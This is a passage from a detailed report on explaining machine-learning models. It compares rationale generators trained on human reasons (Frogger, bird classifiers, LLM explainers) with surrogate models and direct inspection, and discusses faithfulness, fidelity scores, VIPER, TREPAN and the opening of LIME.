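# Post-hoc rationalisation and direct inspection as ways of explaining machine-learning models

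## The two kinds of explanation and how they are judged

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning that aims to give people an understandable account of why a model produced a given output. For example, an agent (a program that chooses actions) might play a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. If the frog steps left, a person watching may want to know why, and there are two quite different ways to get an answer.

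One way to explain a game-playing agent's move is to train a second model on the reasons people give while playing the same game, then have it produce a sentence for the move, such as "I moved left because a car was coming." Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built such a system for the arcade game Frogger in *Rationalization*. They called its output rationalisation, now the usual name for an explanation that justifies an action without necessarily reporting how it came about. The other way is to inspect the agent directly. An engineer can erase the car from the screen and check whether the frog still steps left, or record what happens inside the agent just before the move. A rationalisation is easy to follow but may be false, whereas direct inspection produces measurements of the agent itself that someone still has to interpret.

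An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state of the game. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Numbers describing the screen enter at the first layer. Each neuron adds up the numbers that reach it, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every available move. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a particular input. Training adjusts the weights over many games so that moves leading to a high game score become more likely, without anyone writing in a rule about cars.

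A network like this is a black box, which means that people can observe its outputs but its internal workings are either hidden from them or not understood. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) mentions a hidden case, COMPAS, a score for predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, whose workings are its owner's commercial secret. With the frog's policy, nothing may be hidden, but its workings are still not understood. Its engineers can print every weight and activation, but the resulting long list of numbers doesn't explain why the policy acts as it does.

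### Where the idea of rationalisation comes from

Ehsan and colleagues observe that people sometimes lack conscious access to the reasons for their actions and make up plausible ones when pressed. They argue that since we accept such explanations from one another and find them informative, we might also accept them from a machine.

The classic evidence for this observation comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was of the best quality, and then explained their choice. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it. Because the stockings were identical,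 no property of the fabric could account for the pattern, so the experimenters could establish an influence on the choices without relying on the participants' explanations.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, rather than by remembering how they decided. A stocking's knit, sheerness or weave sounds like a reason for liking it, but its place on a table does not. If they are right, people who never made the choice should give the same reasons. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this in a further experiment. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and reported how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would affect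 the ratings.

The readers' and outsiders' answers were very close, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 (1 would be perfect agreement). For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, both also matched the true effects closely, with correlations of 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses. But the readers' reports of what affected how much they liked her correlated with the true effects at −0.31. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only when it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

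A rationale generator is a second model that learns from human explanations to give reasons for another model's actions. Much like those outsiders, it works from a description of the situation and a stock of human reasons. It is probably right when the true cause of an action is the one a person would think of and wrong when the cause is unusual, but its explanation will read equally well in both cases.

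Researchers disagree about how far the human finding generalises. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics reanalysed the job-applicant study with different statistical methods and found signs that the readers did have access to their own judgements. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that the stocking case is about the causes of a decision process, and that introspection was only supposed to reveal the process itself.

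*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most substantial counter-evidence. In three of its five studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. On average, the stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who saw all of another person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, did clearly worse. So people can pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson set, at least when they know in advance to attend to how they choose and the choice depends on attributes such as size or plot. These studies did not test whether people notice less obvious influences,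 such as an item's position on a table. The broad claim that people don't know how they make their decisions looks too strong, but this report needs only the narrower claim that a person can give a sensible and confident reason for a choice while missing something that shaped it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces or satisfies a person, from faithfulness, the degree to which it describes the process that produced the output. In the stocking experiment, "It was the sheerest" was a plausible explanation but, for most of the shoppers, probably an unfaithful one. "It was on the right" would often have been closer to the truth, but the shoppers thought it absurd.

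Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from husky dogs and called an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the background. "There is snow" is a faithful explanation of that output, but a strange reason for calling something a wolf. Most people would prefer an explanation that pointed to the muzzle and ears, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

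Usefulness is a separate property, as a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system answers questions and colours the words of each question by their supposed importance. In fact, it colours random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking colours, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the colours have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. The colouring would count as a success in an experiment that measured only how well the users did.

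Human ratings of an explanation therefore measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness, which rules out a good deal of common practice. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell by reading an explanation whether it matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Evaluation should also not rely on the correct answers to the task, because a faithful account of a mistake should look mistaken. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case when the stakes are high, for instance when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached reasons to be the model's own.

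A rationalisation can still be true. The frog may well have stepped left because of the car. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that training a generator on human explanations does not guarantee faithfulness, so when its explanation is true, it is true in the way the outsiders' guesses about intelligence were. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, and a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. An account of the frog's policy might be faithful on an empty road but much less so in heavy traffic.

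The philosopher Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and questions whether truth should be the standard. He argues that a simplified stand-in for a black box can give understanding even if it is not entirely faithful, just as scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. This is a reasonable defence of a stand-in that approximates the model, but it gives much less support to a sentence whose wording depends on what human players said about their own games, since that sentence need not approximate anything in the agent.

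### What "post-hoc" covers

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides the field into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a model after training. The term "post-hoc" causes confusion because many readers take it to mean only "made up afterwards". Lipton's post-hoc category includes a second model that learns to produce human players' explanations for a game-playing agent, and he remarks that its sentences may fail to describe the agent's decisions even if they seem plausible. The category also includes saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input to which a model's output is most sensitive. One of his examples is a saliency map for a game-playing network. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, extend his scheme and also group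 heat-maps of a network's input with simpler models that copy a black box.

The term "post-hoc" specifies when an explanation was made but not what it was made from. Rationalisation and direct inspection differ in whether the explanation is computed from the original model.

Guidotti and colleagues divide the field differently, by the problem a method solves. Model explanation aims to produce an understandable model that imitates the whole black box. Outcome explanation aims to give the reasons for a single decision. Inspection aims to produce a picture or text showing how the black box works internally, or why it returns some predictions more readily than others. The fourth problem is building a model that is understandable from the start and so needs no explainer. These groups do not match the contrast drawn here either. They list saliency maps under outcome explanation, next to LIME, a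 method that fits a simple model around one decision. They list integrated gradients under inspection, although, like saliency maps, it scores the parts of an input by the network's sensitivity to them. In the table, a surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce a black box's outputs and interpreted in its place.

| Method | Place in the division by Guidotti and colleagues | What the explanation is computed from |
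|---|---|---|
| Rationale generator | None | A description of the situation and the action, plus what people said in similar situations |
| Surrogate for the whole model | Model explanation | The original model's outputs |
| Surrogate for one decision, such as LIME | Outcome explanation | The original model's outputs on altered copies of one input |
| Saliency map | Outcome explanation; inspection for integrated gradients | The sensitivity of the original network's output to its input |
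| Record of neurons' activity | Inspection | The original network's activations |

Surrogate models fall between the two kinds of explanation. They depend on the original model because they copy its outputs, but many use no information about its internals.

### Three questions for any method

Since the labels settle so little, it is more useful to ask the same three things of every method.

The rationale generator described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) receives a representation of the game, the frog's position, its most recent action and the number of lives left, which is roughly what a spectator would know. It does not receive the policy's activations, so it cannot distinguish between two policies that make the same move in the same situation for different reasons.

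Explanation methods differ in what they are trained to match. A rationale generator is trained to match human sentences, and a surrogate is trained to match the black box's outputs. A basic saliency map is not trained to match anything, because it is calculated from a network that already exists. Training improves a model on whatever its objective measures, so a rationale generator that gets better at matching human sentences produces more plausible explanations.

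Jacovi and Goldberg find that researchers' tests of faithfulness rest on a few assumptions that can each fail. One common test is fidelity, the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the original model. A low score counts against the surrogate, but a high score is weaker evidence than it seems because two models can give the same output for different reasons. For example, if every car on the road happens to have a gap to its left, a policy that steers away from cars and one that steers towards gaps will make the same moves. Another test compares the explanations of similar inputs that lead to similar outputs, assuming that the model's reasoning was similar too. A third removes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. This works best if the parts contribute independently of one another.

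Removing part of the input is one kind of intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an activation to test whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Interventions can test rationalisations as well as measurements. For example, if the rationalisation is "I moved left because a car was coming", a researcher can remove the car and run the agent again from the same position. If the agent still moves left, the car was not necessary for the move, which casts doubt on the rationalisation even if many people found it convincing.

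## Training a second model to give human-sounding reasons

Ehsan and colleagues treat explanation as a translation problem. Their model translates a record of one move in Frogger into an English sentence giving a reason for the move. The record contains the action and the state of the game before and after it. Each state consists of the frog's coordinates and the layout of cars and logs on the board.

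To get the paired examples a translation system needs, the researchers had twelve players from three continents record themselves playing the game and thinking aloud. The players then ran their videos through a transcription service and matched their own remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 pairs of an action and a reason.

The researchers used those pairs to write a grammar instead of training on them directly, because a good reason can be worded in many ways, which makes it hard to mark a machine's sentence right or wrong. The grammar's rules take a move and its surroundings and generate sentences like the ones the players spoke. The researchers ran the grammar on every possible combination of state, action and next state on a map, and kept a fifth of the examples under each rule for testing. They copied the rest until every rule had 1,000 training examples, and blanked out 30%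 of the map's rows in each example to discourage the network from memorising particular boards.

The translator is an encoder-decoder network, a design that researchers had mostly used for dialogue and for translating between human languages. The encoder takes in the record one symbol at a time and compresses it into a list of numbers. The decoder turns that list into a sentence word by word, weighting some parts of the record more heavily than others for each word.

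Ehsan and colleagues call their input the agent's internal representation of states and actions, a term that is easy to misread. The encoder receives the game board and the move, written as a string of symbols, and nothing from inside the policy.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The researchers tested the generator on three maps that differed in how densely cars and logs filled them.

| Map | Rationale generator | Majority baseline | Random baseline |
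|---|---|---|---|
| 25% obstacles | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% obstacles | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% obstacles | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

To score a generated sentence, they compared it with every sentence the grammar can produce, using BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. They discarded sentences whose best BLEU score was below 0.7. For the rest, they looked up the rule behind the closest grammar sentence and counted a match if that rule had also produced the test example. If several rules tied for closest, only one had to be correct. The random baseline picks a random sentence from the grammar, and the majority baseline always picks one from the map's most common rule.

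An accuracy of 0.80 therefore means that the network usually gave the reason that the grammar assigns to that situation. Ehsan and colleagues describe the network's role as learning to reproduce the grammar. It does this far better than the baselines, and on combinations held back from training. But the test cases come from every possible move on the map, whether or not any agent would make it. The test involves no playing agent, so changing the frog's policy would not change the three figures.

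### Three robots that moved alike

A separate study tested whether people find such explanations satisfying. Fifty-three adults imagined living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food packages from outside. The participants watched six videos of Frogger with new artwork, three of success and three of failure, and ranked three robots by how satisfying their remarks were. One robot gave the generator's reasons. Another only announced its action, as in "I will move right". The third displayed utility values, numbers of the kind an agent uses to compare its possible moves.

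The robot that gave reasons received the most first-place rankings, the one that announced its actions the most second-place rankings, and the one that displayed numbers the most third-place rankings. The difference between each pair of robots was statistically significant. In their comments, participants praised the reason-giving robot for explaining itself and for being relatable and fun. One felt able to understand its thinking, though a few thought it talked too much.

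All three robots performed the task identically and differed only in what they expressed, so the ranking measures only plausibility. If anything, participants preferred less faithful explanations, since they liked the numbers least and the numbers were probably the closest of the three outputs to the agent's own computation. This is weak evidence against direct inspection in general, because nobody had interpreted the numbers for the participants.

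### Identical moves get identical reasons

Suppose the cars in Frogger follow the same timetable in every game. One agent responds to the cars, stepping left when one approaches from the right. Another ignores the screen and replays a memorised list of moves that once got a frog across the road. At the fourteenth move, both frogs are on the same square with a car approaching from the right. Both step left, but the second does so only because a left step is fourteenth on its list.

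The rationale generator receives the same board, action and next board for both agents. A trained network gives the same probabilities to the same sentences whenever its input is the same, so both agents get "I moved left because a car was coming." This is true only of the agent that responds to cars, since the other replays its list.

The explanation is G(s, a, s′), where G is the generator, s the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The policy π affects the explanation only through the action it picks, a = π(s), and the state that follows. If two policies pick the same action in s, and the game responds in the same way, G receives the same input. A bigger generator or a larger collection of human remarks might produce better sentences, but it could not recover a difference between the policies that is missing from that input.

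Removing the car would distinguish the two agents, since only the one replaying its list is bound to step left anyway. The generator does not help distinguish them, even with the car removed. Given a step to the left on an empty road, it would produce whatever reason players tended to give for such a step, perhaps that it lined the frog up with the next log. It would be very unlikely to produce "I am repeating a list", because people thinking aloud as they play have no reason to say that.

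The sentence about the car could be called true of the memorised list in a looser sense. The list works because a car arrives at that moment, and a training process that kept only successful lists would have kept this step for that reason. This explains why the move is a good one, but anyone who took it as an account of how the agent chooses would wrongly expect the frog to dodge a car that came late.

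The example is extreme, and an observer could tell these agents apart by watching more games. The generator has difficulty because it is given only one situation and one move at a time. A longer record of behaviour would help, but it could never distinguish two policies that behave alike throughout the record.

### What the Frogger researchers claim for it

Ehsan and colleagues say outright that a rationalisation need not represent the agent's decision-making, so long as it gives some insight into what the agent is doing. They defend rationalisations as explanations for non-experts. For an agent trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action, a faithful answer to "why did you do that?" might be that the action had the highest estimate, from which a layperson learns almost nothing. Without any training, a layperson can understand the kind of sentence a human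 player would say, and the researchers expect such sentences to build rapport and confidence. Rationalisations can also be generated quickly enough for a person and a machine to work together in real time. The researchers recommend adding other methods when someone needs a deeper or more accurate explanation.

This is a fair case for a game companion, or for any machine whose commentary can be wrong without doing much harm. It is harder to accept for the uses the researchers give when they introduce the idea. They describe an operator who works with a robot on a search and rescue mission, asks why it failed, and then decides whether to try again, train it further or report a fault to the manufacturer. The right choice depends on what caused the failure, and a generator without access to the policy can only describe what would have caused a person to fail in the same way. The researchers also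 propose to find out how inaccurate rationalisations can become before people lose confidence in them. If people remained confident in very inaccurate ones, that would be a reason to worry about the method.

### Two styles of reason for one move

*Automated Rationale Generation* reports a larger study by largely the same group. The researchers switched to the word "rationale", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses, and stopped using the artificial grammar. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each action, switched on the microphone and transcribed what they said. Players could correct the text as they went and again at the end. This produced over 2,000 real pairs of an action and a reason, and the researchers trained the network directly on them.

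They built two generators. The focused-view generator received a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, which was all their game-playing agent needed to play well. The complete-view generator received the whole board, but each square had a 20% chance of being blanked out during training. They intended the first to produce short reasons about the frog's immediate surroundings and the second to produce longer ones that covered what might come next.

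In the printed examples, both generators explain the same actions. For a step to the right, the focused-view generator produced a sentence about cars to the left and in front. The complete-view generator produced one that began "I moved right to be more centered" and also mentioned having more time to react. The difference came from how the researchers had set up each generator, not from how the frog chose its step. Two different agents can also be given the same reason.

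In a first study, 128 people watched five short videos of the frog and rated three reasons for each action: one from a generator, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one the researchers had selected as the best human remark. The ratings covered confidence in the frog, how human the reason seemed, whether it justified the action, and whether it helped the rater understand the frog's behaviour. Both generators scored well above the random remarks on all four measures and below the best human ones. The researchers acknowledge that the random baseline is easy to beat, and that beating it is enough to show that the sentences are not nonsense.

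People rated how well a sentence helped them understand an agent, but human players, not a trained policy, had chosen the frog's moves in these videos. In comments on how they judged the sentences, one person asked whether they would have given the same reasons themselves, and another took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author.

Another 65 people compared the two styles directly and preferred the complete-view reasons by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for a robot that had just made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected. Many inferred that the agent with the longer reasons planned ahead, and one thought the other agent was simpler and more prone to error. Both sets of reasons accompanied the same actions, so people were judging the generators while believing they were judging the agent. One participant wanted the detailed reasons to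 help find and fix the faulty step in the robot's reasoning, but a rationale generator cannot support that use, however detailed its sentences are.

### Justifying a bird's name

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a similar generator for an image classifier that names the species of a bird in a photograph. They distinguish introspection, which explains how a network determines its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. Their example of introspection is "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification would be that the bird has red eyes. They chose to generate justifications because they thought people who don't know computer vision might find them more useful.

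The text generator receives the name of the species the classifier predicted and a list of 8,192 activations from the layer just before the classifier's output. The Frogger generators never received activations from the network whose output they explained. Even with this access, whether the generator's sentences are faithful depends on what training rewards. Here, training had two parts.

One part, the relevance loss, penalises the generator when it fails to predict the next word of a human-written sentence about the photograph. The sentences came from a collection covering 11,788 images of 200 species, and the people who wrote them were describing birds rather than explaining a classification. The other part rewards sentences that single out the species. The generator produces a sentence w, and a separate text classifier, which never receives the photograph, estimates from w alone the probability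 of the bird's true species C. That probability is the reward, R(w) = p(C | w). Training minimises

L − λ E[R(w)],

where L is the relevance loss, E is the average over the sentences that the generator might produce, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

A sentence scores well under this formula if it sounds like a human description and names features that distinguish the species. The formula doesn't measure which features the image classifier relied on. Even if the classifier had learned to recognise grebes by the water behind them, a sentence about their red eyes would score just as well, and a sentence about the water would probably score worse.

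Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system on 91 images, from 1 (best) to 5. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78. A version that received only the species name, and so produced the same sentence for every bird of that species, came second at 2.92. A version that received the image but not the name averaged 3.11. The gaps are small, but they suggest that a generator can do much to satisfy an expert by stating what is typical of the species.

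The species name also introduced false details. When the researchers gave the generator photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole with the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured bird, it mentioned colours that were not in the pictures. The label had made certain colour words more likely, whatever the photograph contained. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), the follow-up to this work, acknowledges that such systems may mention an attribute because it is common in the species, even when the image contains no evidence of it. The researchers asked people to check the older generator's sentences against 2,000 photographs, and only 52.10% of the sentences were correct in every phrase.

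To fix this, they added another model, the phrase-critic, to check the explanations. The system samples 100 candidate sentences, splits each into phrases such as "red beak", and uses an existing model to find the region of the photograph that best fits each phrase. The phrase-critic then scores how well the phrases and regions match overall. It learned by comparing real descriptions with altered ones, such as one that changed a yellow belly to a yellow beak. Choosing the highest-scoring fluent sentence raised the share of fully correct sentences to 61.97%.

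The phrase-critic compares the sentence only with the photograph. Even a perfect one would guarantee that the bird has a red beak, but not that the beak influenced the classifier. The system's explanations of why a bird is not some other species have the same limitation. One such explanation might be that a bird is not a Red Faced Cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill. To produce that sentence, the system looks for an attribute that is typical of cormorants and fits the photograph badly. It does not test whether the bill mattered to the classifier, which would require lengthening the bill in the photograph and running the classifier again.

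### Language models as the second model

Large language models can already give fluent reasons for almost any action, so researchers no longer need to record players and train a generator on their remarks, which was the most laborious step. But a language model also has built-in assumptions about what agents usually do, and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly these can mislead.

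Their main experiment is close to a real version of the two frogs. In a simulated search and rescue mission, a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the true reason for every move. Agents following the Rescue policy deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while agents following the Search policy explore first. In some situations, both policies lead to the same move now but different moves next. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain such moves, and a human expert marked 20 of its explanations for each policy and method.

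With no information about the agent's past behaviour, GPT-4 identified the right strategy 70% of the time for Rescue agents and never for Search agents. Its answers were based on the assumption that any agent on a rescue mission would put rescuing first. Giving it examples of the agent's earlier states and actions did not help, as it was then right 60% of the time for Rescue agents and still never for Search agents. A newer language model might use a different assumption, but it would still need one when both types of agent make the same move in the same situation.

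A summary of how the agent behaves across many situations did help. The researchers trained a surrogate for the agent, a decision tree (a branching set of yes-or-no tests) that copies its moves. To explain a move, they gave GPT-4 the tests along the branches that led to it, written as text. For a Search agent, these were mostly tests of whether rooms had been explored, so GPT-4 could infer that the agent was exploring. It now identified the strategy 90% of the time for both policies, but a Search agent's specific goal only 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say nothing guarantees that the explanations represent the agent's actual decision process, a limit that applies to any record of behaviour.

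They also ran a study with 29 people. Participants predicted the agent's next move significantly better with explanations based on the tree than with those based on examples of past behaviour, but they did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but had liked it as much or more because it could have been right for another agent. Participants also could not reliably identify the false statements. Asking them only which explanations they preferred would not have revealed the difference between the two methods.

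In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) change the generator's training target to explanations from which other language models can infer the agent's decision. The generator receives the context but not the decision. In the combat game StarCraft II, the context is the preceding states, actions and rewards. The other models read the context and the explanation and estimate how likely each possible decision is. The generator earns more reward the more likely they rate the agent's actual decision, and a further network corrects for errors in their estimates. In StarCraft II, GPT-4o could infer the true decision from 76.4% of the explanations, against 58.2% for a generator that had only imitated example explanations. When the researchers masked any place where an explanation stated the decision, the figure fell only to 74.3%.

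This improves on Frogger, where the generator was given the move and so could not get it wrong. An explanation that points to the wrong move now lowers the generator's reward. But any text that leads a reader to the right move earns the reward, whether or not it gives the agent's actual reasons. The frog that avoids cars and the frog that replays a list of moves would supply the same training data as long as they made the same moves, so they would get the same explanations.

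Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, test the more basic question of whether a language model gets the facts of the environment right. They used a model checker, a program that works through every possible state of a small environment and calculates the exact chance of reaching the goal from each. The results show which action is best or worst, which of two states is safer and where the dead ends are. They asked three language models such questions about seven environments, including a slippery grid and the river-crossing puzzle with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70% and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, below the 51% for random answers.

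They argue that every explanation of a policy's decision consists of facts like these, so passing is necessary for faithfulness. This holds for an explanation such as "left was the safest move", but not for "the agent is repeating a memorised list", which can be true whichever move is safest. Their questions also concern the best possible play rather than any particular agent. A perfect score would show that a model can analyse the game thoroughly, as a good commentator should, but not that it can explain why this agent moved left.

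*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale is enough for researchers to credit a language model with generating a rationale, but not with explaining the decision. Such a rationale can still be useful for communicating a possible reason or suggesting a hypothesis.

Some recent systems rely less on the language model to invent reasons. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses it to summarise an agent's whole policy in text. Part of the evaluation was an objective task in which people had to identify the agent, and they did at least as well with the summaries as with selected demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. Stock human reasons would be of little use in such a task, because a description that fits every agent cannot identify a particular one.

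*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moves further from the Frogger design. Its five language-model agents interpret a user's question, select an explanation tool, write and check any code it needs, and put the result into words. The answer may describe which state variables mattered most to an action, the action's expected outcome, or what would have happened under a different action or policy. A language model still writes the sentences and can misreport a result. But the reasons are supposed to come from analysing the policy, so a researcher can check each sentence against the tool's output.

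## Training a simpler model to copy the outputs

The decision tree that helped GPT-4 explain the search and rescue agents was a surrogate. A surrogate, unlike a rationale generator, learns from the original model's outputs, so anyone can compare its outputs with the original's.

A global surrogate copies a model across all its inputs, while a local surrogate copies it only near one input to explain one output. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, if-then rules and linear models as the kinds of model that researchers generally accept as understandable. A linear model multiplies each part of the input by a weight and adds up the results.

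### Extracting a tree from a network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a trained network without using the network's internals. Ordinary tree-learning programs divide the training examples into smaller and smaller groups, so they have few examples left for choosing the tests on the lower branches. TREPAN generates new examples that would reach a given branch and labels them with the network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

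TREPAN next extends the tree at the point that receives the most inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. Craven and Shavlik capped each tree at 15 tests to keep it readable, though a single test could combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three are true".

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | Accuracy of the extracted tree | Fidelity of the extracted tree |
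|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four tasks, the extracted tree was more accurate than a tree trained directly on the data, so copying the network preserved some of what it had learned. However, in *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that matched a network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. Several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The few cases in which a surrogate and a network disagree may be the ones that account for the network's advantage.

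### Copying an agent's policy

Copying a game-playing agent is harder because each move affects which states come next. A tree that learns only from the network's games has no examples of how to recover from a mistake that the network never makes. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this with a method called VIPER. The network plays the first round of games, and the most recent tree plays each later round. After every round, VIPER records the move the network would have made in each state the games reached and trains a new tree on all the examples so far.

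VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a bad move is costly. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward expected if the network keeps playing, and Q(s, a) is the future reward expected if the agent takes action a first and the network plays from then on. If every action leads to much the same result, the weight is close to zero and the tree can ignore the state. This keeps the trees small. On the arcade game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes achieved a perfect score, whereas an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. Even so, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, anyone can trace the rules behind a VIPER tree's move, but the deep trees are too large for a person to work through.

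A perfect score does not show that the tree plays the way the network does. The Pong network receives images, while the tree trained to copy it receives seven numbers, such as the ball's position and the paddle's velocity, so a branch that tests the ball's velocity may not correspond to anything in the network.

Bastani and colleagues found a clearer difference in a simplified version of Pong. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in trials, but a program that can check every possible starting position found one from which the tree could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

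The researchers repaired the tree by adding one test and then proved that it never loses. They could do this because they meant the tree to replace the network. Once the tree makes the decisions, its branches are the actual rules, and its fidelity to the network no longer matters.

### What a fidelity score leaves open

For a black box f, a surrogate g and a set of inputs X,

fidelity(g) = (1/|X|) Σ 1[g(x) = f(x)],

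where the sum runs over every x in X, |X| is the number of inputs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not.

Suppose a bank's black-box model refuses all 50 loan applicants from postcode A and accepts all 50 from elsewhere. An auditor who has the decisions but not the addresses trains a surrogate that refuses anyone with a low income. Forty-six of the applicants from postcode A have a low income, as do 4 of those from elsewhere.

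| Applicants | Number | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode A, low income | 46 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Postcode A, higher income | 4 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Elsewhere, low income | 4 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Elsewhere, higher income | 46 | Accepts | Accepts |

The models agree on 92 of the 100 applicants, so fidelity is 92%. If we raise the income on the form of one of the 46 low-income applicants from postcode A and run both models again, the surrogate switches to acceptance, but the black box still refuses. The surrogate matched the black box on all 46 of these applicants, yet "Your income is too low" was the wrong reason for each of them, so agreement on outputs does not establish why the black box refused them.

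If the auditor had known the addresses, a tree could have split on postcode and scored 100%. But an auditor can't be sure of having every attribute a black box uses, and even a perfect score would cover only the inputs in X. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) notes that for any classifier and dataset, some decision tree agrees with the classifier on every example in the dataset but may disagree elsewhere. The choice of inputs can change the score greatly. If the auditor tested the surrogate on invented applicants, half from postcode A and half poor, with no link between the two, its fidelity would fall to 50%.

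Requiring a guarantee over a whole population of inputs is one way to make the score less dependent on a particular dataset. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, which uses statistical theory to estimate how many examples a tree needs for such a guarantee. The guarantee would not have helped the auditor, because the income rule has high fidelity in a population where income and postcode are correlated.

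Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a similar mistake affected the debate about COMPAS, the secret score for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could match a black box that uses only the other two. The surrogate therefore could not show whether COMPAS depended on race. Such errors can also favour the model's owner. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a surrogate can match an unfair model closely while looking much fairer.

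*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses the term external fidelity for agreement on predictions alone. Replacement models, which stand in for parts of a network, are meant to match its internal steps as well as its predictions.

### LIME: a surrogate for one decision

A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and yet behave simply near a particular input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relies on this. Its explanation of the output for an input x is

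ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

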